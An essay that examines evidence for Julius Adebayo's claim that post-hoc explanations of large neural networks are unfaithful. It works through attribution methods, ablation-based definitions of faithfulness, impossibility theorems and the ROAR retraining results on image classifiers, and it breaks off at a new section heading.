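# Are post-hoc explanations of large neural networks faithful? The evidence from ablation tests

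## The claim and the explanations it concerns

A neural network that classifies photographs computes its answer using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out the reason for the answer by reading those weights. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to give the reason for one output, computed after training and without changing the training itself. Researchers have published dozens of methods for producing these explanations. People use them to debug models, look for flaws in training data and decide whether to rely on a prediction, for example when reading medical scans.

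An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the network. One that is right about the network is usually called *faithful*, which roughly means that its scores match what happens to the output when someone removes the thing scored. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), a false but convincing explanation is dangerous because it gives people unsupported confidence in a model.

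In *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a talk at a 2023 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Julius Adebayo said the evidence consistently shows post-hoc explanations to be unfaithful for "large-scale deep nets, under standard training regimes". Two years earlier, in *Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging for post hoc explanation*, Adebayo (2021) had said only that such methods may not be faithful or useful. Others were also dissatisfied. Srinivas (2026) traces the position paper *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* back to the same workshop, which he helped to organise.

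The claim covers three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, training-point rankings and concept attributions. It is limited to large networks, so a faithful explanation of a small one is no counterexample. It is also limited to ordinary training, so the result might differ if the training changes. Adebayo ended the talk with recipes for overcoming the problem and with models that are interpretable by design. He has since pursued the second idea at the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company with Adebayo as last author, presents a language model of that type. He therefore has a stake in the claim, which is a reason to look for experiments by other people too. The abstract of the talk names no experiments, so readers have to assemble the case from the published studies.

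### Three explanations of one prediction

Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". The animal is standing in snow, as were most of the wolves in the training photographs. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier demonstration of such a case, in which an explanation method revealed that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

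A feature attribution scores each pixel of the photograph by its importance to the answer "wolf". If the network relies on the snow, the snow pixels should score high and the animal's face should score low.

A training-point ranking orders the training photographs by their estimated effect on this one answer, so photographs of other wolves in snow should rank near the top. The standard tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates, without retraining the model, how the output would change if a given photograph had been left out of the training set.

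A concept attribution gives a score to a concept that a person would recognise, such as "snow". The analyst first has to locate that concept in the network's internal activity. The best-known method for image classifiers is TCAV, which measures how much an output such as "wolf" depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

The boundaries between the three are loose. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines the first two by tracing a prediction to particular regions of particular training images, which here would be the snow in one old photograph. Madsen and colleagues ask the same three questions of a language model, with words or word fragments (tokens) in place of pixels. But their search through the training data returns the texts most *similar* to the output in the model's representation, and they explicitly do not claim that those texts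 influenced the output. Similarity does not imply anything about the effect of removing a text, so an ablation test can show a ranking to be unfaithful only if the ranking is meant to measure influence.

### Computing a feature attribution

Most of the experiments concern feature attribution methods, which differ enough that a result about one may not hold for another. Here $S_c(x)$ denotes the score that the network gives to class $c$ on an image $x$ with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_d$.

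The simplest method takes the gradient of that score:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

This yields one number per pixel value, which measures how fast the "wolf" score changes when that value changes by a tiny amount. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out the main weakness, saturation, in which a feature can matter a great deal overall while the score is locally flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the common network operation that turns negative numbers into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no credit.

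Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the full change. The scores always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

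Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. A black pixel differs from a black baseline by zero, so it gets a score of zero even if the wolf's black nose determined the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this dependence with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each variable a score of ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0). Neither result is a mistake, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

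Guided backpropagation, which comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the gradient is calculated. A computer obtains a gradient by working backwards through the network, layer by layer, and guided backpropagation discards the negative values at every ReLU on the way. This produces sharp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", which suggests that it explains poorly why the network chose one of them.

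SmoothGrad addresses a different trouble. Raw gradients fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the results:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well and that little changed beyond 50 samples. Two variants start from the same noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of the mean. A pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared score equals the square of its SmoothGrad score plus its VarGrad score. If a pixel's gradient flips between +1 and −1 from one noisy copy to the next, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the other two give it 1. A pixel with a steady gradient of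 1 scores 1 under SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared but 0 under VarGrad. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the variants performed very differently from plain SmoothGrad.

Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each grid's $Z$ cells to get a weight, and then add up the weighted grids:

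$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the networks they describe, and they enlarge it to the size of the photograph. The grid is fine enough to separate the wolf from the snow but too coarse to show a whisker.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The method, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a grey square across the image and records the classifier's output at each position. A patch's importance is the drop in the score for a class, such as "wolf", when the patch is covered. These importance scores are themselves ablation results, so they agree trivially with any test that covers the same patch with the same grey. They can still mispredict the effect of removing several patches at once, or of removing one patch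 in a different way.

SHAP also removes features, but in many combinations. It borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Now add the features one at a time in some order $\pi$, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives after its predecessors $P_i^\pi$. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $d!$ orders:

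$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \Big]$$

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey call infeasible in general beyond about 20 features. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. The common approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a random sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The values also depend on what the network receives in place of an absent feature, which someone has to choose.

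Methods with such different definitions often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Two clearly different orderings of the same pixels cannot both exactly match the results of the same ablation test, so some of these explanations must be at least partly unfaithful by any single ablation standard, though disagreement alone does not show which ones.

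### Ablation, control rankings and standard training

Ablation means removing something and recording how the output changes. To remove a training photograph, the experimenter retrains the network without it, which takes a lot of computation. To remove a concept, the experimenter edits the network's internal activity. Removing a pixel is more awkward because the network needs a number at every position, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value, such as grey or blur.

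Attribution scores and ablation results can disagree even for a very simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives each variable ½. Yet setting either variable to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so the two matter equally when removed one at a time. The Shapley values are also equal, but each is half the size of the measured effect.

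On real images, a fall in accuracy after removing the top-scored pixels proves little on its own, because removing almost any large set of pixels lowers accuracy. The test therefore needs a control ranking made without looking at the model. Hooker and colleagues used two. One was random, and an explanation method that cannot beat it does no better than guessing. The other was a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges in the picture. This is a useful control because many heatmaps also trace the outlines of objects, so the filter's output can pass for an explanation even though it does not depend on the network.

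The remaining term in Adebayo's claim is standard training. It means choosing the weights $\theta$ that minimise the prediction error $\ell$ over the training examples and asking for nothing else:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Madsen and colleagues attribute the problems of post-hoc explanation to what this formula leaves out. It does not define what a missing patch or word means, so the output after a removal may reflect how the network reacts to unusual inputs. It also does not keep the gradient steady over changes as large as a removal, or make the internal activity divide into concepts that a person would recognise. The argument is plausible, but its conclusion is weaker than the 2023 claim. It shows that standard training does not guarantee faithful explanations, and Madsen and colleagues grant that each kind of method can in principle succeed. Experiments are needed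 to determine whether the methods do fail.

The boundary of "standard" is also slightly unclear. Some language models are trained to predict masked words, so they already see masked inputs during training. This gives them part of what the formula above usually leaves out, even though the training was designed only for prediction and not for explanations.

### How large the networks were

"Large-scale" has meant different things over the years. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet and two smaller collections of photographs. They chose it partly because its accuracy was close to the best of the time and it trained in a reasonable number of hours, which mattered because their method required training five new networks for every modified version of the data. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, along with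 a network of only six layers.

More recent work on explaining language models studies much larger networks. Madsen and colleagues present Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights, about three hundred times as many as a ResNet-50, though still well short of what they call frontier scale. Because it was built to be interpretable, it is not an example of a model with standard training. They report that their measures of interpretability improved as such models grew, but this is not evidence about ordinary models of the same size.

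The image results come mostly from networks that are small by present standards, largely because the most careful tests require retraining, which is too expensive to do with the biggest models. Since the image experiments hardly vary network size, they cannot settle whether explanations get worse as models grow.

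## Faithfulness defined by ablation

An explanation is usually called faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed the tests that NLP researchers had used for this property and found no consistent formal definition behind them. Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with the network's reasoning, so every test measures a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because these proxies rest on different assumptions and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

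Ablation is the most common proxy for faithfulness. Anyone who can run the model can check whether an explanation's scores match the effects of removals, but running the model is not enough to check most of the properties that people confuse with faithfulness.

### Plausibility, usefulness and stability

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, which they say may be the worst case of all. They argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Comparing a heatmap with the regions that people marked as relevant has the same problem, since it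 would penalise a heatmap for correctly showing that a classifier relies on snow if people hadn't marked the snow. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the explanations that highlight content words will make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model worked. So a study showing that users perform better with explanations is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

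Stability means that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image is stable even though it doesn't depend on the network. Some people also want explanations to be stable across models, which can conflict with faithfulness. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, and faithful rankings of the features would then differ between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this conflict as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof.

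A stronger objection to the ablation definition is that removing inputs cannot distinguish two networks that compute exactly the same function by different internal routes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues make a related assumption with their axiom of "implementation invariance", which requires identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. Someone who rejects these assumptions can say that agreement with ablation is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Adebayo's claim that explanations fail only requires it to be necessary.

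### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues give a more exact definition with two conditions. Their definition is relative to a model, a family of interventions (the removals or edits that count) and a tolerance $\xi$. The first condition, *agreement*, concerns the logit $\ell_y$, which is the model's raw score for an answer $y$. The attribution scores imply a predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ for each intervention, and this has to be close to the change that someone observes on running the altered input:

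$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

The second condition, *validity*, requires that the model was trained on such altered inputs or that its behaviour on them was explicitly regularised during training. Masking a word is valid for a language model trained on masked text, but covering part of a photograph with a grey square is not valid for an ordinary image classifier. According to Madsen and colleagues, gradient methods violate agreement, while occlusion and SHAP as usually applied violate validity.

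Agreement compares the explanation with the model, whereas validity concerns only the model and the intervention, so improving the scores cannot fix a failure of validity. If "faithful" includes validity, most removal-based explanations of a classifier trained in the standard way are unfaithful before anyone runs an experiment, and the 2023 claim becomes true largely by definition. This definition also suits the company's own model, which sees masked text in training. It seems more informative to treat validity as a requirement on the test, so that an invalid removal makes the result inconclusive.

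### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most tests check something weaker than agreement. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores. The deletion curve plots

$$D(k) = m(x \setminus R_k)_j$$

against $k$. If the explanation has put the important features first, the curve should fall early.

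DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, define two related measures. For a set of words $r$ that the explanation selects,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words are kept, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

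When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\Big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of five cut-offs, $r_k$ contains the words up to cut-off $k$, and $r_0$ is empty. They re-run the same model each time, whereas ROAR trains a new one for every fraction removed.

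Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results for the same ranking. DeYoung and colleagues compared several rankings with a random one on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. One ranking used attention weights, the numbers by which a network mixes information from different words. It did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness, with an average drop of 0.105 when the top-ranked words were removed, against 0.081. It did worse than random on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.583 against 0.487. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input, beat random on both, with 0.437 for comprehensiveness and 0.389 for sufficiency.

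All these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the deletion curve unchanged but ruin agreement as Madsen and colleagues define it.

### Two inputs that can stand in for each other

A very small function shows why the choice of removals matters so much. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1:

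$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

At the point (1, 1), the output is 1. If removing an input means setting it to 0, then the output after removing $x_1$ is still $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and the same is true for $x_2$. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Similarly, the wolf photograph might contain two patches of snow, either of which is enough to produce the answer "wolf".

The gradient at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs, because the function is flat there. For integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the straight line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$ and the output along it is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards. Each input therefore gets

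$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (1 - 0)\int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

To turn the scores into predictions, multiply each gradient by the size of the change and add up the scores of whatever is removed:

| Removed | Actual drop in output | Drop predicted by the gradient | Drop predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

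If we remove one input at a time, we will conclude that the gradient is faithful and integrated gradients are not, but if we remove both, we will conclude the opposite. A deletion curve does not help, because it runs 1, 1, 0 whichever input is removed first, so every ranking of these two inputs gets the same score.

The gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and here it is correct for any change that keeps the sum of the inputs at 1 or more. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) distinguishes a feature's sensitivity, which is in units of output per unit of input, from its contribution, which is in units of output. Its example is $\sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$ at (0, 0). The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine term. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*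 (2024) concludes for the same reason that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on a prediction.

These differences come from curvature. Large networks are not linear, which is largely why they are useful. For a linear model, the gradient multiplied by the change in the input gives the exact effect of a removal. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that every attribution method with three common properties (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) reduces to gradient times input on a linear model, and stays close to it on a sufficiently smooth model.

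### The argument in premises

Adebayo's claim can now be set out as an argument:

1. If an explanation is faithful, its scores match the effects of ablation.
2. The ablation tests measure those effects.
3. Explanations of large networks with standard training fail the tests.
4. Therefore, such explanations are unfaithful.

The argument is valid only if "the effects of ablation" means the same thing throughout. In the example above, integrated gradients would fail a test of single removals, but that would not refute a claim that the scores describe only joint removals.

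Premise 2 is open to the objection about unusual inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues raised it in 2017, writing that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of the perturbation from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. So they justified integrated gradients by axioms, properties that any good method ought to have.

Axioms are an alternative to premise 1, since they can be used to judge a method without removing anything. But a method can satisfy axioms and still be wrong about the effect of removing an input. In the example, any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs equally must give each input 0.5, which is off by 0.5 from the effect of removing that input alone. The axioms also don't single out one method by themselves. Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof singling out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods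 and the path in advance.

### Must one score per feature summarise interactions?

Shrikumar and colleagues' interpretation of the saturation example directly challenges premise 1. Removing either input alone makes that input appear not to matter, and they consider this a failure of ablation as much as of the gradient. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference and assigns credit even where the output is flat. However, removing both inputs does reveal the effect they want to capture. So their objection is to removing features one at a time, and it does not refute premise 1 if the test includes joint removals.

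But then no set of scores may be able to pass. Ancona and colleagues stated the requirement in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). An attribution with scores $\phi_i$ satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$$

In the example, Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0 and Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1, so no pair of scores satisfies both. If each input gets a score of $a$, the prediction is off by $a$ for a single removal and by $1 - 2a$ for the joint one, and the larger of these errors is smallest at $a = \tfrac13$. The best possible scores therefore have a maximum error of a third of the output, compared with a half for integrated gradients and the whole output for the gradient. With $d$ features there are $2^d - 1$ possible removals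 and only $d$ scores to describe them. Adding a score for each pair or larger group soon makes the list too long for anyone to read.

Real networks show the same trade-off. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image in the order ranked by integrated gradients and in the order ranked by one-pixel occlusion. Beyond about 20 pixels, the integrated gradients order changed the output more. They argued that occlusion better describes each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better describes features acting together.

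The sensible response is to require a good match instead of a perfect one. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes a version of Sensitivity-n that does this by measuring the correlation between the summed scores and the output changes over random sets of $n$ features. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness in general should be a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation, so it must lose information and will deviate from the model on some inputs. Counterexamples are therefore easy to find and not very instructive.

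If "unfaithful" means "not exactly faithful", then almost any short explanation of almost any nonlinear model, even a small one, is unfaithful, and this has little to do with how the model was trained. The claim is interesting only if the mismatch is large for removals that people care about. Failing to beat a control ranking would certainly count as a large mismatch.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend heavily on the standard used, as an experiment from Guide Labs shows. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that a score has no fixed meaning until its author states the question it is meant to answer. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that routes each token through a few of many sub-networks and was not trained to be interpretable. The scores should have added up to the change in output, but with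 200 steps the median discrepancy was 47 per cent of that change. Even so, removing tokens in the order of their scores beat random orders for 91 per cent of the generated tokens tested, and the size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. The post-hoc explanation therefore passed a deletion test, which depends on the order of the scores, even though the scores were poor measures of how much each token contributed.

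### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some people think it has been mathematically proven that popular methods are unfaithful. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

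The user in the theorem wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to $\delta$ from its present value. For example, would a higher credit score raise or lower an applicant's predicted risk of default? The user has two hypotheses and must choose between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. The theorem states that

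$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves this limit, with ½ for each.

An example with one variable shows the idea behind the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so that completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. Compare $f(x) = x$ with a function $g$ that rises as $3x$ until $x = \tfrac12$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so $x$ gets a score of 1 in each case. But $f$ is rising at the input while $g$ is falling, and a user cannot tell from the score which function the model has learned. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model that has both.

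They need two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image usually does. Second, the model class must be rich enough to include functions that behave as required near the input and differently elsewhere. Reasonably sized ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

This result supports the argument about ablation less than the title suggests. Removing $x$ by setting it to the baseline of 0 lowers the outputs of $f$ and $g$ by exactly 1, which matches the score. Integrated gradients therefore pass this ablation test on the same functions that show they are uninformative about small changes. But the result does matter when the replacement value differs from the baseline. Setting $x$ to ½ lowers $f$ by 0.5 and raises $g$ by 0.5, although the scores are identical.

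The theorem is also about the worst model an architecture can represent, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range, to test whether the attributions showed which features mattered and the direction of the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The networks were small, with about 80 per cent accuracy on the hardest image set, CIFAR-10, and the test changed one pixel at a time. The experiments are decent evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived functions, but they don't show what happens when someone removes a large region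 from an image given to a large network.

Even where the theorem applies, researchers can still learn about the model's behaviour by running it on many altered inputs instead of inferring it from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. But they calculate that, for a watermark of ten pixels, it takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model to detect a 1 per cent change in output from a 5 per cent change in the pixels with over 90 per cent sensitivity.

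## Removing pixels and retraining: the image results

Hooker and colleagues found a serious problem with deletion tests on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent, not far above guessing, when they greyed out 90 per cent of the pixels at random. A new network trained on photographs with 90 per cent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still in the pictures. The original network's accuracy had fallen by 76 points, about 63 of them because it had never seen pictures like these.

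This result supports Sundararajan and colleagues' earlier objection about unusual inputs. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to avoid this problem.

### How ROAR works

Hooker and colleagues started with a trained ResNet-50. For every training and test image, they computed an explanation of the network's score for its predicted class and ranked the pixels by that explanation. They then replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the dataset's average red, green and blue values. They trained a new ResNet-50 from random starting weights on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, averaging the results of five such networks.

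Low accuracy is good for the explanation. If a ranking really puts the important pixels first, then removing them should leave a new network with little to learn from. A ranking $e$ beats guessing at a given fraction $t$ if

$$\text{accuracy}(t, e) < \text{accuracy}(t, \text{random})$$

where both accuracies belong to retrained networks.

This test takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings, including the controls and several variants of each method, on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). They used five fractions of pixels and two versions of the test, one that removes the top-ranked pixels and one that keeps only those, so they had to create 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 rounds of training.

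Retraining is necessary because a network that has never seen scattered grey dots may treat them as evidence of something, such as a texture. If grey dots appear throughout the training images, the new network can learn to ignore them.

Hooker and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example had 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

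The random number $z$ determines the label $y$. The vector $a$ has only four non-zero entries, so four of the 16 features carry information about the label. The term $d\,\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share in different amounts, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. They fitted a linear model and compared three rankings of the features: the correct one, a random one, and the correct one reversed, which puts the 12 uninformative features at the top.

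Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the upside-down ranking, so a deletion test would have given the worst possible ranking a fairly good result. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained. The difference comes from the shared noise $\eta$, which a linear model can cancel by subtracting some features from others. The model therefore gives weight even to features that carry no information about the label. Removing those features stops the old model from cancelling the noise properly, but a new model can do so with the four that remain.

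But the original model did depend on the 12 uninformative features. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper asked what ROAR measures, given that it never tests the original model.

### Most rankings lose to random, but two win easily

The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained after the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels were removed. The last three rows show variants of the plain gradient.

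| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

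The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all do worse than random on all three datasets, and worse than the edge filter. On ImageNet they are 3 to 7 points worse than random. This is unlikely to be chance, since in an earlier workshop version of the paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, the accuracy after random removal was uncertain by only about 0.13 points. On Birdsnap the gap is 22 points for integrated gradients. Plain SmoothGrad does worst there, with accuracy of 65.44 per cent after the "most important" tenth of the pixels is removed and 65.02 per cent after nine tenths are removed.

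These networks had standard training and the methods are well known, so the results directly support the premise that explanations fail ablation tests.

Guided backpropagation does slightly better than random when 10 per cent of pixels are removed, although Hooker and colleagues write that the three base methods do worse than random at every fraction. It leaves a lower accuracy than random removal on ImageNet (72.29 per cent against 72.65), Food 101 (80.06 against 80.66) and Birdsnap (58.47 against 60.11). At 30 per cent it does worse than random on all three. The exception matters a little because someone who looks at a heatmap usually attends to the brightest few pixels, not to the order of the other 90 per cent.

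SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are a much bigger exception. Applied to the plain gradient on ImageNet, they bring accuracy down to about 11 per cent, more than 50 points below random removal. They also work with integrated gradients, where accuracy falls to 29.41 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared and 25.25 for VarGrad, and with guided backpropagation, where it falls to 15.53 and 14.93. With only a tenth of the pixels removed, accuracy is already lower for SmoothGrad-Squared on the plain gradient (69.35 per cent) than for random removal (72.65).

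These two methods are also post-hoc, so ROAR supports only the claim that several popular post-hoc explanations of such a network fail, not that all of them do.

### What squaring does by itself

SmoothGrad-Squared squares and averages, and in the workshop version Hooker and colleagues tested each step separately on ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. Accuracy was 63.71 per cent after random removal and 67.76 with the plain gradient. Squaring alone lowered the gradient's figure to 62.31, slightly better than random. Averaging 15 noisy copies without squaring did worse than the plain gradient, at 70.29. Doing both lowered the figure to 10.79, although the reported spread between runs was almost 8 points.

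Squaring helps because pixels with large negative scores can be important too. It ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value of their scores. Suppose the wolf's black nose matters to the network. Brightening the nose would lower the "wolf" score, so the gradient there is negative, and a signed ranking puts the nose at the bottom, below pixels that don't matter. The nose would still be in the picture after ROAR removed the top 90 per cent of pixels, whereas a ranking by magnitude would have removed it early. Hooker and colleagues similarly conclude that the size of a score may be much more informative about a feature's importance than the score's sign.

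But this explains only about 5 of the 57 points that separate the plain gradient from SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues leave the rest as an open question. VarGrad omits the squared SmoothGrad part of the SmoothGrad-Squared score and does about equally well, so the useful signal seems to be how much a pixel's gradient fluctuates under noise, not its average value. The pictures also suggest, according to a reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper, that the successful variants remove whole objects, while the others leave enough scattered pixels for a new network to recognise what was there.

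Removing scattered pixels from a photograph is a weak intervention because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a few remaining pixels can substitute for many missing ones. In the workshop version, a network trained on images with 99 per cent of the pixels removed at random still reached 45.40 per cent accuracy.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

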